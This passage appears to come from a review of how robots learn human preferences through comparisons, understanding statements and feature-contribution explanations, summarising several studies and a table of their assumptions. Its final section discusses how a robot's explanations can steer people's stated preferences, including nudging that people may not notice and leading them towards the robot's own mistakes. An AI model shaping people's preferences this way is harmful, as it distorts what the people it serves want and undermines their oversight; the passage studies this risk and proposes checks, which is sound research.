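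Both the prior and the explanation significantly improved the learned reward, and neither was significantly better than the other. Using both worked best, and the benefit was larger than the sum of their separate benefits. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and lowered workload from about 25 to 17 points out of 100. However, people didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they didn't significantly prefer having explanations. As in the earlier study, the robot always knew which feature previous teaching had neglected.

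Comparisons were also much less physically demanding than guiding the arm. Participants rated physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 in the earlier study. Overall workload was also lower, but not significantly, and the two studies had different participants.

### When the person chooses the lesson

A robot that chooses the questions can't take advantage of the person already knowing what they want. Suppose eight rules for setting a table are equally likely. The robot's best question rules out four of them on average. A person who knows the right rule might give an example that rules out six, but only if they know which rules the robot is still considering.

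*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) studied a learner that estimates what its teacher thinks it knows, an ability called *second-order theory of mind*, or ToM-2. Thirty people taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards, such as putting red cards in one bin and blue cards in the other. Teachers may keep showing typical examples of the rule and forget to rule out alternatives, such as sorting by shape. When the learner detected this kind of mistake, it told the teacher what they seemed to be teaching and which alternative was still possible.

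People chose more informative cards with this learner than with two other learners that only described their own uncertainty. They also found its feedback more useful, but they weren't significantly more confident and didn't finish significantly faster.

*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) applies the idea to reward functions and to robots with several teachers. If one family member teaches a robot where the cup goes while another is out, the second may later teach it the same thing again, unaware that the robot has already learned it. The researchers call this mismatch *teacher-model drift*. In their method, a person teaches by creating two arrangements and marking the better one. The robot reports what it has learned in the same form, called an *understanding statement*.

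A ToM-2 robot chooses the pair that should best correct the teacher's picture of what the robot knows, rather than a pair that summarises its average belief. If the teacher thinks all eight rules are still possible but the robot has already ruled out six, the best statement would show the teacher that those six have been ruled out. The statement must be consistent with the robot's belief, so the robot can't exaggerate what it has learned to get a better lesson.

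In simulations with 10 to 30 features, a robot that chose its own questions needed about 1.6 rounds per feature to reach a fixed level of alignment. Teachers who always knew what the robot had learned needed 0.8 rounds per feature. Four teachers who took turns without seeing one another's lessons needed 1.1, and ToM-2 statements reduced this to 0.95. Statements of the average belief helped with ten features but not with 20 or more.

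The researchers then asked 101 people to teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Participants took turns with a simulated teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. ToM-2 statements led to significantly better final alignment than either no statements or statements of the average belief, but the effects were small, at 0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations. Final alignment also depends on what the simulated teacher taught. When the researchers counted only the improvement during participants' own turns, ToM-2 statements were still better than no statements but not significantly better than statements of the average belief. This is reasonable evidence that telling teachers what a robot has learned improves their teaching, but the benefit of tailoring the statements to each teacher is less certain.

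The study also included conditions in which the robot chose the questions, but Mirenzi and Admoni don't analyse those conditions. Their evidence that teachers can choose better lessons than the robot therefore comes from the simulations.

### Rejecting the robot's reasons

*REVEALE*, a 2023 workshop paper by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, has people judge the robot's reasons, whereas the methods so far have them judge or demonstrate behaviour. In one example, a self-driving car learns from recordings in which drivers always stop for people walking dogs. The car might have learned to stop only for people with dogs, for any person or dog, or for anything at all, including a plastic bag, since all three rules fit the recordings.

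A human tester picks a familiar situation, such as a person crossing with two dogs, and asks the car to explain its reward there by showing how much each feature contributes. If the dogs contribute almost nothing, the tester can tell that the car might not stop for a stray dog, even though no recording contains one. The tester then rejects the explanation, and the car offers alternatives from other reward functions that fit the recordings. The tester ranks these in pairs, and the car uses the rankings to update its belief about the reward function. It then tries again, until it passes every test.

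In theory, each ranking halves the set of possible reward functions on average, so seven should eliminate more than 99% of them. This assumes the explanations are random, which real ones may not be. In the later conference version, Mahmud and colleagues needed 64 rankings to reach the highest accuracy with weighted sums of features and 256 with neural networks. If the reward is a weighted sum, one correct explanation from the tester is enough, but giving it amounts to writing down all the weights, which most people can't do.

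In the dog example, explanations worked much better when they showed the direction of a feature's effect on the reward as well as its strength. An explanation that shows only the strength can reveal that dogs matter, but not whether the car should stop for them.

Across five simulated settings, the method often led to the best possible behaviour in situations that the training data didn't cover. Adding more training data of the same kind eventually stopped helping, because it still left out those situations. But all the feedback was simulated, and the theory assumes that testers never make mistakes. A real person could find it hard to rank dozens of explanations correctly.

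### What each method needs

| Method | What the robot shows or tells the person | What the person does | What it assumes about features |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robots That Know What to Ask* | The feature it is uncertain about | Gives new demonstrations | The robot's list includes everything that matters |
| *Asking Smarter Questions* | The uncertain feature and two trips | Chooses the better trip | The same, and the robot has correctly identified the neglected features |
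| Mirenzi and Admoni | Two arrangements that convey what it has learned | Creates a new pair | The person and the robot use the same features |
| Mahmud and colleagues | How much each feature contributes to the reward | Accepts or rejects the explanation, then ranks others | The features include those that matter, and the person can reason about them |

Choosing between two trips is probably the easiest of these tasks. Creating a useful pair of arrangements takes more thought, and the person has to already know what they want. Ranking explanations may be the hardest, because the person has to reason about weights without seeing the resulting behaviour.

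None of these methods can add a missing feature. A full list of contributions gives the person the best chance of noticing an omission, but they would then need another method, such as a feature trace, to correct it.

### When an explanation steers the answer

Any message that changes how people teach might also change what they say they want. The clearest evidence comes from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers deliberately tried to influence people's answers. Participants learned the scoring rules of a delivery game, then compared pairs of partial routes. Some saw the total reward for each route, some saw how far it fell short of the best possible play, and some saw neither. The two numbers can favour different routes, because a route that collects coins now may lead away from a larger prize. Nobody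 told participants to use the numbers, but their answers shifted significantly towards whichever number they saw.

Training people to use one of the numbers also changed their answers, but rewording the question did so only in some settings. The researchers wanted answers that fit the learning algorithm's assumptions, not to change what people wanted, and in most cases this improved the learned reward functions.

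The numbers in the first experiment came from the true reward function, which a real robot wouldn't know. A TVA robot would have to calculate them from its current estimate of that function, so it might lead people towards its own mistakes.

In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020), 36 people taught a model to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Seeing the reasons for a prediction, as well as the prediction itself, seemed to help people who knew the task well give better answers, but it seemed to make people who knew less more likely to agree with wrong predictions. The study was small, the effect was only borderline significant, and it didn't significantly harm what the model learned. The researchers could also check people's answers against real incomes, whereas there is no such record to check when someone isn't sure how much they care about a laptop.

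*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) reports that answering a language model's questions didn't shift people's preferences, which is some evidence against a strong steering effect. Questions may be less risky than reports of what a robot has inferred, because they don't necessarily suggest an answer. A robot that says "I'm uncertain about the laptop" directs a person's attention to it, while one that says "I think you don't mind the laptop" also gives them a conclusion to accept.

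Directing a person's attention to one feature can still limit what the robot learns. In the table of possible questions, choosing between the short and long paths gives 0.30 bits if the person considers both length and the laptop. If they consider only the laptop, as instructed, the choice gives 0.21 bits and reveals nothing about how long a detour they would accept. In simulations by Merker and colleagues, combining explanations with the standard method eventually led to worse rewards than using the standard method alone. This didn't happen with human participants after ten questions, perhaps because people told to focus on one feature don't completely ignore the others. Some participants did feel constrained, and one wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature. The researchers suggest widening the focus as the robot learns.

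People may not notice that a robot is influencing them. Callaghan and colleagues describe their statements as a way to "nudge" teachers, and they found that people taught better without necessarily being aware of it. This seems harmless when the teacher has a fixed card-sorting rule to teach, but it would be more worrying if the person were still deciding what they wanted.

The studies of robot teaching don't show how serious this risk is, because the researchers gave participants the goals. If a robot asks someone about a laptop they had never thought about, they may decide that they ought to care about it. To reduce this risk, the robot could first ask whether the feature matters at all, as Merker and colleagues suggest. It could also ask some questions without an explanation. If those answers pointed to different weights from the answers given with explanations, the robot's wording may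 have influenced the person.
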